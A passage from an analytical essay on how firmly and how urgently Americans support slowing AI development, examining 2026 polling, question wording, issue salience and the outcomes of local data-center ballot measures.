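- **Cost.** Does the person still want the policy when it means giving up something else?

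The librarian should pass the stability and counter-argument tests easily, and the roofer should often fail them. The wording test is less decisive. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Krosnick and Howard Schuman showing that features of a questionnaire sway all types of respondents, even those who clearly have opinions. Failing the cost test is also ambiguous, because a person can want something strongly and still want something else more. Passing it is informative, since a person with no real opinion has no reason to give anything up for it.

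### Whether the same people give the same answers

The best evidence on the stability of support is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of the first group, 1,241 (93%) also took the second survey.

Over those four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. But individual answers can change a lot while the totals stay steady. If everyone had answered at random each time, with a 65% chance of saying "too little", 42% would have said it in both surveys and about 46% would have switched, yet the totals would have matched. Annenberg did not publish how many people switched on this question.

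It did publish correlations between people's two answers to some other questions. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for expected effects of AI on the country over ten years and 0.55 for views on building data centers nearby. In Converse's model, people either never change their answer or answer at random, so the correlation equals the share who never change. Under that model, 64% of people would have a settled view of AI's effects. The calculation left out 152 people, presumably because they had answered "not sure" at least once, and counting them as having no view lowers the share to about 56%.

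Those shares are probably too low. Annenberg also asked people how often they had used AI in the past month, and the correlation for that question was 0.66. Some people had changed their habits, and others may have called the same habit "many times" in March and "a few times" in July, so the correlation doesn't mean that a third of Americans invented their answers. Opinions on AI's effects were nearly as steady, so much of their instability may come from vague answer choices, as Achen argued.

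People's answers to different questions also follow a consistent pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, support for more regulation rose steadily with pessimism about AI, from 43% of those who expected very positive effects to 83% of those who expected very negative ones. Random answers would not produce this pattern, although a passing mood could affect both answers in one sitting. But 12% of the most pessimistic group said the government had already done *too much* to regulate AI. A few of them may distrust government even more than they distrust AI, but others probably misread the question or answered carelessly.

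Opposition to local data centers, by contrast, rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. Random switching tends to cancel out, so a 12-point rise means that people really changed their minds. All of the growth was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition shrank slightly. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%. These opinions were new enough for a few months of events to change them, and they seem to have become firmer as they changed.

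Opinions of AI in general have also swung. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025 "good" led by 20 points, and in March 2026 the two answers were tied at 39%. People who base their view of the pace of AI on whether AI seems good for the country may therefore not hold that view for long.

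Annenberg did not ask about the pace of AI. Adding AP-NORC's question to a third and fourth survey of the same people would help fill that gap. If Converse was right and the changes in their answers are random, answers a year apart would match as well as answers four months apart, because random variation doesn't grow with time. If people were changing their minds, answers further apart would match less well.

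### How much the question matters

In April 2023, soon after an open letter from technology leaders called for an AI pause, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in support across three wordings. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, while one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 of them signing.

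That more neutral description may have lowered support for the pause by 7 to 10 points, but YouGov also tried a version that included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The two organizations used different panels, which could explain part of the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one in every version. Rethink Priorities warned that such questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions" on a subject that was new to most people.

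A June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) offers a cleaner comparison because it asked the public about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The proposals also differed (59% supported national-security testing, while 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation), so wording explains only part of the 19-point range. On all eight questions, support for oversight was at least two and a half times opposition.

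Support for stopping development was much less steady. AIPI described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to what other pollsters call a pause. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Similarly, support for an identically worded ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safeguards.

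A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least can give all these answers without contradiction, so the drop from 63% to 21% is not proof of nonattitudes. But it does affect how to interpret pause polls. When a question asks only whether people support a pause, they have to imagine the alternative, and many probably imagine that nothing will be done. Verasight's 67% for a pause in 2025 is close to AIPI's 63% for a ban over no regulation, but only about one voter in five seems to put stopping development first. AIPI's exact numbers should be treated with caution because it recruited volunteers from online panels and campaigns for AI safety rules, though it has little to gain from making a lack of regulation look popular.

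Concrete details can also move people in either direction. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), people gave mostly skeptical spoken answers to abstract questions about AI in war. But when the interviewers told them that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality approved. Questions about the pace of AI are also very abstract, so a specific slowdown might prove less popular than the general idea, just as a specific data center proved less popular than AI in general.

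### People who agree with anything

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, from politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. AIPI's three highest results, between 82% and 86%, all came from questions that asked people to agree or disagree. In one of them, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed.

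If a share *a* of people agree with every statement and a share *T* of the rest really hold the view, a poll will show *a* + (1 − *a*)*T* agreeing. When the poll shows 82%, *T* is 80% if one person in ten always agrees, and about 78% if one in five does. With agreement bias at these rates, a large majority of the people who don't always agree would still hold the view.

Smaller majorities are more vulnerable to automatic agreement. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If one in five respondents agreed automatically, *T* would be just under half. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey in which people explained their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, often naming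 the pandemics and nuclear war mentioned in the statement. The statement's wording had prompted the objection, much as Zaller and Feldman would expect.

The lack of an alternative probably inflated AIPI's highest figures more than agreement bias did. People can agree that companies shouldn't build uncontrollable AI without weighing that rule against anything else. A pollster could measure agreement bias separately by reading a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such AI before they can control it. If 8% disagreed with the original but 18% agreed with the reverse, about 10 points of the agreement would be automatic. The main finding on pace needs no such correction, because AP-NORC gave people a choice of three answers.

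### Hearing the other side

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's environmental effects and others negative ones. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for government subsidies to adopt it. So counter-arguments can weaken support for regulation, even when they concern environmental benefits, which are hardly the best argument against safety rules.

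The stronger arguments against slowing AI concern China, jobs and government incompetence. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious (2026) played messages about AI to focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Participants raised some of these objections themselves. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that China would carry on if the United States slowed down, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. They had evidently thought about the objection and found a policy that addressed it, which isn't how people with nonattitudes behave. Focus groups are too small to show how common such people are, and their members have more time to think than someone filling in a survey.

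Besides counter-arguments, political leaders may also change people's minds. In Zaller's theory, people take many of their opinions from leaders they trust, so those opinions are only as firm as the leaders' positions. In a later essay, Zaller accepted that some attitudes are harder to shape and that his model had overlooked them. According to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies as of March 2026, so opinion had not yet faced much pressure from leaders. The drop among Republicans between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls may be an early result of that pressure, or only a difference between the pollsters.

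No experiment has clearly shown how much arguments against a slowdown reduce support for one. Annenberg's panel would suit such an experiment because the center already has its members' earlier answers. If researchers gave a random half of the 1,241 people the China argument before asking about slowing AI, they could detect a drop of about 7 percentage points or more. Asking again two months later would show whether the argument had changed people's views or only affected their answers while it was fresh in their minds.

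### What people would give up

Pollsters have repeatedly asked voters about one drawback of slowing AI, losing ground to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had much the same result, so the preference seems to have lasted. Voters also wanted to protect the lead and slow China down, so preferring stricter rules meant risking something they valued.

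A different wording produced less than a majority. In March 2026, when Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader, and 23% were not sure. The same side led in both surveys, but the 23% who said they were not sure when the question offered that option are the most likely to hold nonattitudes.

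Losing the AI lead may also matter less to people who think the United States has already lost it. In June, 36% of adults thought China was already ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call American leadership extremely or very important (54% to 34%). The China argument should therefore reduce support for slowing AI most among Republicans, who already support it less.

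An international agreement would reduce this drawback, but voters are split on whether to work with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats were on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other.

In the most careful trade-off study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could measure how much each one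 affected people's choices. The method also avoids agreement bias, because people had to choose one proposal from each pair and couldn't agree with both.

Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, about four times the difference made by either of the other features. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people had to choose on other grounds. In the remaining 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The preference was weaker in India and too small in China to rule out chance.

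A 60–40 split is a real but modest preference, well short of the 82% or more who agree with AIPI's statements. The study also asked about the purpose of regulation, and a person can want rules that put safety first without wanting AI to arrive later. "Innovation" is a vaguer loss than a lower salary or a delayed cancer drug. Slower medical progress may be the hardest loss for supporters of a slowdown to accept. In Annenberg's first survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists, with 57% expecting AI to do good and 16% expecting harm. None of these surveys asked whether people would wait longer for cures in exchange for slower AI.

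### Which parts of the support are weak

| Opinion | Over time | Across wordings | Against counter-arguments | With a cost attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI more | Total steady; switching by individuals unknown | Majority in every AIPI version | Falls after hopeful messages about the environment | Ahead of the China objection, by 10 points in one poll |
| AI is moving too fast | Total steady during 2026; no re-interviews | Majority in most polls | No direct test | No direct test |
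| Pause AI, or ban more powerful systems for now | Majorities in 2023 and 2025, from different pollsters | 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative | No direct test | No direct test |
| Stop local data centers | Opposition up 12 points in four months | 57% or 38%, depending on the alternative | No direct test | No direct test |

Support for regulation is the firmest, and weak support is a poor explanation for how little people have done about it. Support for a pause is weak in the sense that most of it moves to other options when voters can choose safety standards instead. Two-thirds favor a pause, but a better estimate of the share who would fight for one is about a fifth.

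It is harder to tell how firmly people believe that AI is moving too fast, but a rough calculation limits how much of their inaction weak support could explain. If Converse's harsh model holds, only 56% of adults have a settled view of AI's pace, as with its effects, and 64% of that group think it is too fast, as in the public overall, then about 36% of all adults firmly believe that AI is moving too fast. That is still far more people than have ever voted, donated or marched over it.

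## Whether the support is a low priority

If most people who want AI slowed are like the school librarian who votes based on her insurance premium, their opinions are real, but they put groceries, health care and war ahead of AI whenever they have to choose. Political scientists use *salience* to mean how high an issue ranks among the things a person weighs when judging politics or deciding to act.

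Pollsters have several ways of measuring salience. In 2026 they produced figures for AI that ran from 1% to 77%.

### Ways of asking what matters

- Pollsters can let people answer in their own words. Nearly every month Gallup asks Americans to name the "most important problem facing this country today", as FOX 13's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* quotes it.
- They can have people choose from a list. For Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters picked the "biggest issue facing the country today" from 16 options in random order, and then the second biggest.
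- They can have people rate issues one at a time. In 2018 Gallup asked how much each issue would matter to people's vote for Congress, from "extremely important" down to "not that important".
- They can ask what decided a vote, usually in an exit poll on election day or a survey soon afterwards.

Good Authority, a political science site, notes that researchers have no universally accepted method for measuring how much an issue matters to people. Each method has a drawback. People answering in their own words may forget something they care about. A list reminds them, but only of the issues the pollster included. When people rate each issue, a worried person can call all of them extremely important. People asked what decided their vote may not know.

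### What the open question leaves out

Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005) that answers to the open question mix up whether an issue is important to people and whether it is a problem. An issue is important to people if they care about it and have a meaningful opinion on it, and it is a problem if they are not getting what they want. Clean drinking water is important to almost everyone, but few people whose taps run clean would call it the country's biggest problem.

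Wlezien started from a standard model of voting, in which voters compare their position on each issue with a politician's. Each issue has a weight for its importance, and a voter's weights add up to 1. The problem on each issue is the distance between what the voter wants and what she gets. Multiplying the weight by this distance gives the importance of the problem, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product.

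Take an invented bookkeeper who wants AI slowed. The distances run from 0 (she has what she wants) to 10.

| Issue | Weight | Distance | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 0.40 | 7 | 2.8 |
| AI | 0.20 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Health care | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Immigration | 0.15 | 4 | 0.6 |

If Gallup calls, she names the cost of living, and her wish to slow AI does not show up in the results. If prices then settle and her distance on the cost of living drops from 7 to 4, its product falls to 1.6, and she names AI the next time Gallup calls. Neither her opinion of AI nor the weight she gives it has changed.

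Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* question shows that people can name an issue less often because conditions have improved or because other problems have displaced it. The share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis, to 13% in November 2018, though they hadn't stopped caring about their wages. In July 2020 the share was only 9%, although unemployment was above 10%, because the pandemic and the protests over police violence had displaced the economy in people's answers.

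Wlezien estimated how much of the movement comes from changes like these. From 1973 to 2000, two measures (an index of the economy's health and how much Americans disliked Russia) accounted for 73% of the variation in economic answers and just under 60% of the variation in answers about foreign affairs. Changes in importance could explain at most the rest. The most relevant figure for AI is that the same two measures accounted for about 68% of the variation in how often people named a problem that was neither economic nor foreign, even though neither measure tracks anything about those problems. By that pattern, inflation and the Iran war would have kept AI out of many people's answers in 2026, however worried they were about it.

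That 68% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of cause and effect. The analysis covers only 28 years, and the Cold War ended and the economy boomed at about the time Americans began naming many other problems, so some of the match may be coincidence. The argument that one issue crowds out another doesn't depend on the exact number, though.

Asking for the most important *issue* instead of the most important *problem* hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers "strikingly similar". People may also read the question differently. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, pointed out that some people name the issue that matters most to them and others the one they think tops the national agenda. In Britain's 2005 election, people often named issues that were prominent in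 the campaign without knowing much about them. An American who took the question to be about the national agenda in autumn 2026 might have said "inflation" even if she was more worried about her son's job prospects as a programmer.

### Where Gallup counts worries about AI

Gallup sorts people's answers into categories, and none of them is AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. In August and September 2026, 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category. In most of the previous five months, the figure was below half a percent.

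Some worries about AI must fall under other categories. An answer such as "robots are taking everyone's jobs" probably counts as unemployment. But the categories that seem most likely to contain such answers are small. In September, 1% of adults named unemployment, 1% wages, 1% the environment and 2% the gap between rich and poor. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, they and the technology group together would have made up no more than 6% of adults.

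Inflation is a larger category, at 13%, and the argument is stronger here. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that 3% of voters in NBC's October poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. It argued that this figure understates the issue's importance, because voters object to data centers mainly for raising electricity prices, and the cost of living was the top concern in the same poll. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm TrueDot that supports the claim about voters' main objection. Higher electricity bills were their leading worry about data centers, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI itself at 15%.

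But voters who are angry about their power bills don't necessarily want slower AI, and people have plenty of reasons besides data centers to say "inflation", including the cost of groceries, rent and gasoline.

The environment offers a clearer test. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data center in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned environmental harm. Yet only 1% of Gallup's respondents called the environment the country's most important problem. Nearly all the people who object to data centers on environmental grounds must therefore rank something else higher, so Gallup's sorting can't explain why they are missing from its results.

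People who can name several problems don't mention AI much either. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), adults listed the problems on their minds for the coming year. The ten specific issues they named most often ranged from immigration (44%) to taxes (13%) and didn't include AI. The survey was done in December 2025, before 2026's news about AI agents.

A pollster could settle the matter with a follow-up question: "Does AI make this problem better or worse?" A Swedish survey came close. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), whose title means that people expect AI to make nearly everything worse, reports a March survey of 2,013 people. They rated how big a problem each of a range of issues was and whether AI would improve or worsen it within five years. They rated war and terrorism, along with crime, as the biggest problems, and expected AI to worsen both. They were most pessimistic about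 AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment, while health care was one of the few areas where they expected it to help. So at least in Sweden, a good deal of worry about AI concerns its effects on other problems.

### How one electorate gives 1% and 77%

The table sets out what American voters and adults told pollsters in 2026.

| Poll | What people did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% technology |
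| Cygnal, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October | Named the most important of 15 issues in their vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Rated how much an issue counted in their vote | 56% AI and data centers "crucial" or "major" |
| Fox News, May | Rated how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation | 77% "extremely" or "very" urgent |

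The low figures come from questions that made people choose between AI and all other issues, and the high figures come from questions that didn't. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

An issue rated alone can reach 77% without being anyone's priority. According to Balara, 80% of the voters in that Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation when regulating AI, so their sense of urgency reflected some view of what regulation should do. Among voters under 30, 69% called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Slightly more voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for the matter (54%) than gave it to the federal government (51%). A voter who thinks companies are mainly responsible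 can find the problem extremely urgent and see no reason to base a Senate vote on it.

In NBC's exit poll, as Lundry reports it, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, well below government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Only 23% called AI and data centers crucial, and the separate AP Voter Poll found about one in four. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". The networks have long pooled their exit polling, so CBS and NBC may be describing the same survey.

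People's general mood also affects how important they rate issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats were out of power and angry in October, and angry voters may well rate every issue as extremely important.

TrueDot tested how much the form of the question matters by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves just before the election. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Chance could explain a gap of about 4 points between groups of this size, but the gap was 24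 points.

OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in data centers looking unimportant to voters. But a random split is hard to slant, and the 57% is almost the same as NBC's 56%, which suggests that TrueDot's sample was not unusual. If exit-poll voters overstated AI's influence in the same proportion, the 56% would shrink to about 32%. The yes-or-no version could also give too low a figure, because some people say no to finish a survey faster. Probably between a third and a half of voters gave data centers any weight.

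Few of the congressional staff Punchbowl News surveyed in April expected AI to be among voters' top issues. Given the 1% and 3% figures, that expectation seems to have been fairly accurate. But far more people than the staff may have imagined were ready to give the issue some weight.

### Whether a low rank means that AI can't decide votes

There is evidence that people's statements about their priorities are a poor guide to how they vote, which would make a low rank matter less. In 1979 and 1980, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, added questions on how important each issue was to the respondent. A voter who rates an issue as important should be more likely to choose the candidate who agrees with her on it. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tried several question formats and ways of coding the answers, and in every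 case the ratings added "little or nothing" to predictions based on people's positions.

That result casts doubt on both the high figures and the low ones. The 56% who called AI and data centers a major factor may have voted the same way without the issue, and someone who never mentions AI to a pollster might still turn against a candidate because of it.

In the model Wlezien used, an issue's effect on a voter's choice between two candidates is its weight multiplied by how far apart the candidates are on it. Suppose the bookkeeper's two candidates for Senate differ by only 2 points on the cost of living, since both promise to bring prices down, but one is 8 points closer to her on AI. The cost of living then contributes 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 to her choice, and AI contributes 0.20 × 8 = 1.6. AI decides her vote, although the cost of living is her most important problem and has twice the weight.

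The reverse was probably more common in 2026. If both candidates say nothing about the pace of AI, or say the same thing, the issue doesn't affect the choice between them, however much weight voters give it. Reason made this argument about data centers, noting that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that so many Republicans had also turned against data centers that the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. The parties' positions on slowing AI were even less clear, and many adults trusted neither party on the issue.

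A voter may fail to act on AI because it ranks low, or because the ballot gave her no way to act on it. Post-election questions can't separate the two. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. They may have been naming unpopular industries, since they gave up nothing by endorsing a crackdown. But people who wanted something done about AI and hadn't seen it on the ballot would probably have answered the same way.

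An experiment with invented candidates would do better, partly because it doesn't ask people to explain their choices. Researchers would show 2,000 voters five pairs of candidates each, with positions on slowing AI, prices, health care and immigration assigned at random, and ask which one they would vote for. The two candidates would differ on AI in about half of the 10,000 pairs, enough to measure its effect to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the candidate who wanted AI slowed won 52% of those pairs while the one with the more popular plan on prices won 65%, AI would be a low priority when people vote. If AI moved as many votes as prices did, the obstacle in 2026 would have been the candidates voters had to choose from.

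Low priority limits other kinds of action more than it limits voting. Donating, protesting and phoning a legislator take time that a person could spend on another cause, and people can do them without waiting for a candidate. Even if everyone in the NBC poll who named AI data centers also thought that AI was moving too fast, they would make up only about one in twenty of the people who hold that view. The number of Americans who had made slowing AI their cause by the autumn of 2026 is about what that share would suggest, or somewhat lower.

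### A low rank that is rising

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, placed AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in early 2026, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In the same slides, 57% of Americans said the pace of AI was too fast, so most people held this view even though the public as a whole ranked the issue low.

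A large rise is easier from near the bottom, and an issue could climb faster than all others for a year and still rank 20th. Gallup's figures moved even less, with technology going from below half a percent in July to 1% in August. The real change may have been tiny, since Gallup rounds. Reason pointed out that NBC's 3% for data centers is far above what it would have been in 2024, when hardly anyone was thinking about them.

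Elsewhere in the world, how much of a priority AI seems to be also depends on the question. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so the low ranking wasn't because people were happy with AI.

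A 2026 survey by the British firm Public First gave a much higher figure. Just over a third of its more than 18,000 respondents in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and great-power rivalry. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Those in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, while those in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive.

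Public First surveyed different countries from Seismic and let people choose more than one concern, so its result doesn't show that concern had risen sharply since Seismic's survey. Of the differences between the surveys, the phrase "for the next five years" probably matters most. Someone who sees AI as a future danger can leave it off a list of today's problems and put it near the top of a list for 2031. In Wlezien's terms, the gap between what she wants and what she has is small now, and she expects it to grow.

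This would help to explain why so many people say AI is moving too fast while so few do anything about it, since a bill due on Friday is more pressing than a worry about the future. It also means AI could rise among people's priorities without any campaign persuading them, as the harms they expect begin to reach them. Blue Rose Research found a gap between broad concern about jobs and immediate personal concern. In March 2026, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones could appear, compared with 56% who worried that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

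### Which worries move people

Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic also tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what might raise the salience of AI. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and warnings about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group.

The paper offers several psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives. The paper also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then jumped in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

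The researchers raise a counterexample to their own finding, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed an American city after a nuclear attack and affected public opinion, although nuclear war also threatens humanity's survival. They argue that viewers could picture such an attack because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions of them had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, the finding about extinction may not be permanent. The researchers tested the messages before the AI agent incidents of 2026 and before Jacob Coxon's warning went viral. Viewing a warning isn't the same as mobilizing, but a message that nobody wanted to think about would hardly have spread so far.

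Another limit is that the study measured how people responded to messages in a survey, which the climate experiments showed can differ greatly from what they do afterwards. Its authors also work in advocacy and want to find a message that mobilizes people, though that gives them no particular reason to prefer a message about jobs to one about extinction.

Blue Rose Research has a larger body of evidence pointing in the same direction, from experiments on more than 1,000 political videos made between January 2025 and March 2026. AI ranked 29th in importance, but populist messages about it raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic the firm tested. A low rank in a survey therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent when someone raises the issue.

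Such messages don't necessarily persuade people to want AI slowed. The sample script in the slides warns that AI will eliminate most jobs, then promises a guaranteed new job, free health care and protection from losing one's home, paid for by the corporations that profit. None of these measures would slow AI. When the firm asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54% chose creating well-paid new jobs and 17% chose direct payments, but slowing the technology wasn't among the options. Worry about children could similarly lead to age limits on chatbots. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the audience at the event Mills describes that voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than about one specific thing AI was doing.

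Campaigners for a slowdown would want to know which warnings increase demand for that policy. They could show random groups of 1,000 people a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message. Everyone could then send their representative one of two prepared letters, asking either for slower AI development or for help for displaced workers. If about one in ten people sent the letter asking for slower development, the experiment could reliably detect a rise of about 4 percentage points. The jobs message might produce the most letters overall, while the extinction message might produce the most letters asking for slower development.

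## What people have done: data center votes, campaigns and protests

Until 2026, Americans had almost no chance to vote on AI separately from other issues. On November 3 of that year, voters in ten states came close to having one, with 41 data center measures on their local ballots. The side against development won 40 of them, according to a tally for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

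| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
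| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission or terms for a particular project or site | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Review requirement for some developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The vote in Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. The proposed review would have covered other developments as well as data centers, so some voters may have had other projects in mind. Reason counted one fewer win for opponents, but it published the afternoon after the election, two days before Ballotpedia, whose figures account for every measure.

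Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and four of those concerned parcels of land for a single $6 billion project in the town of Wilmington, so the total represents fewer than 41 separate verdicts. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. Still, six other local votes earlier in 2026 all went the same way.

### What a secret ballot shows

Because the ballot was secret, these votes measure private preferences on data centers more directly than any poll. Someone already in the booth can vote on one more measure with almost no effort, and doesn't have to rank data centers against other issues. A voter who cares most about her insurance premium can choose a senator on health care and also vote against a data center on the same ballot.

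If opponents had been hiding their views from pollsters, data centers should have done worse at the ballot box than in polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% of adults opposed building one locally. Suppose that opposition averages 70% across towns and that towns typically differ from that average by about 10 points. A majority would then favor data centers in about one town in 44, or roughly one of the 41 measures. So the November result is what we would expect from the polls, without any hidden opposition.

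The 10-point spread is a guess, though, and a count of wins is a crude measure. Such votes also often take place in towns where a project has already angered people. Comparing vote shares with polls from the same towns would be a better test. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure in April to require a public vote on large local tax subsidies for development. Gallup found that 76% of Midwesterners opposed local data centers. The questions differ, but the vote share was lower than the poll figure, and it would be higher if people were hiding their opposition from pollsters.

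People also oppose data centers openly. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were against new projects. If people were afraid to object, opposition would be lower at these meetings than in polls. It is higher, probably because people who mildly support a data center rarely give up an evening to say so. Some supporters may also be keeping quiet in front of angry neighbors.

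The votes fit the low-priority explanation well. Cygnal found that AI drove only 1% of people's votes in the same election, yet voters opposed data centers on nearly every measure that dealt with them alone. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the event Mills covered that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the places that passed restrictions.

The votes are weaker evidence of how firmly people hold these opinions. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that when Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban, the measure had no formal opposition and the developer had already withdrawn. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people say they know much about data centers, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found many people unsure about them or unfamiliar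 with them. A well-funded campaign might therefore change some minds.

### Water, power bills or AI

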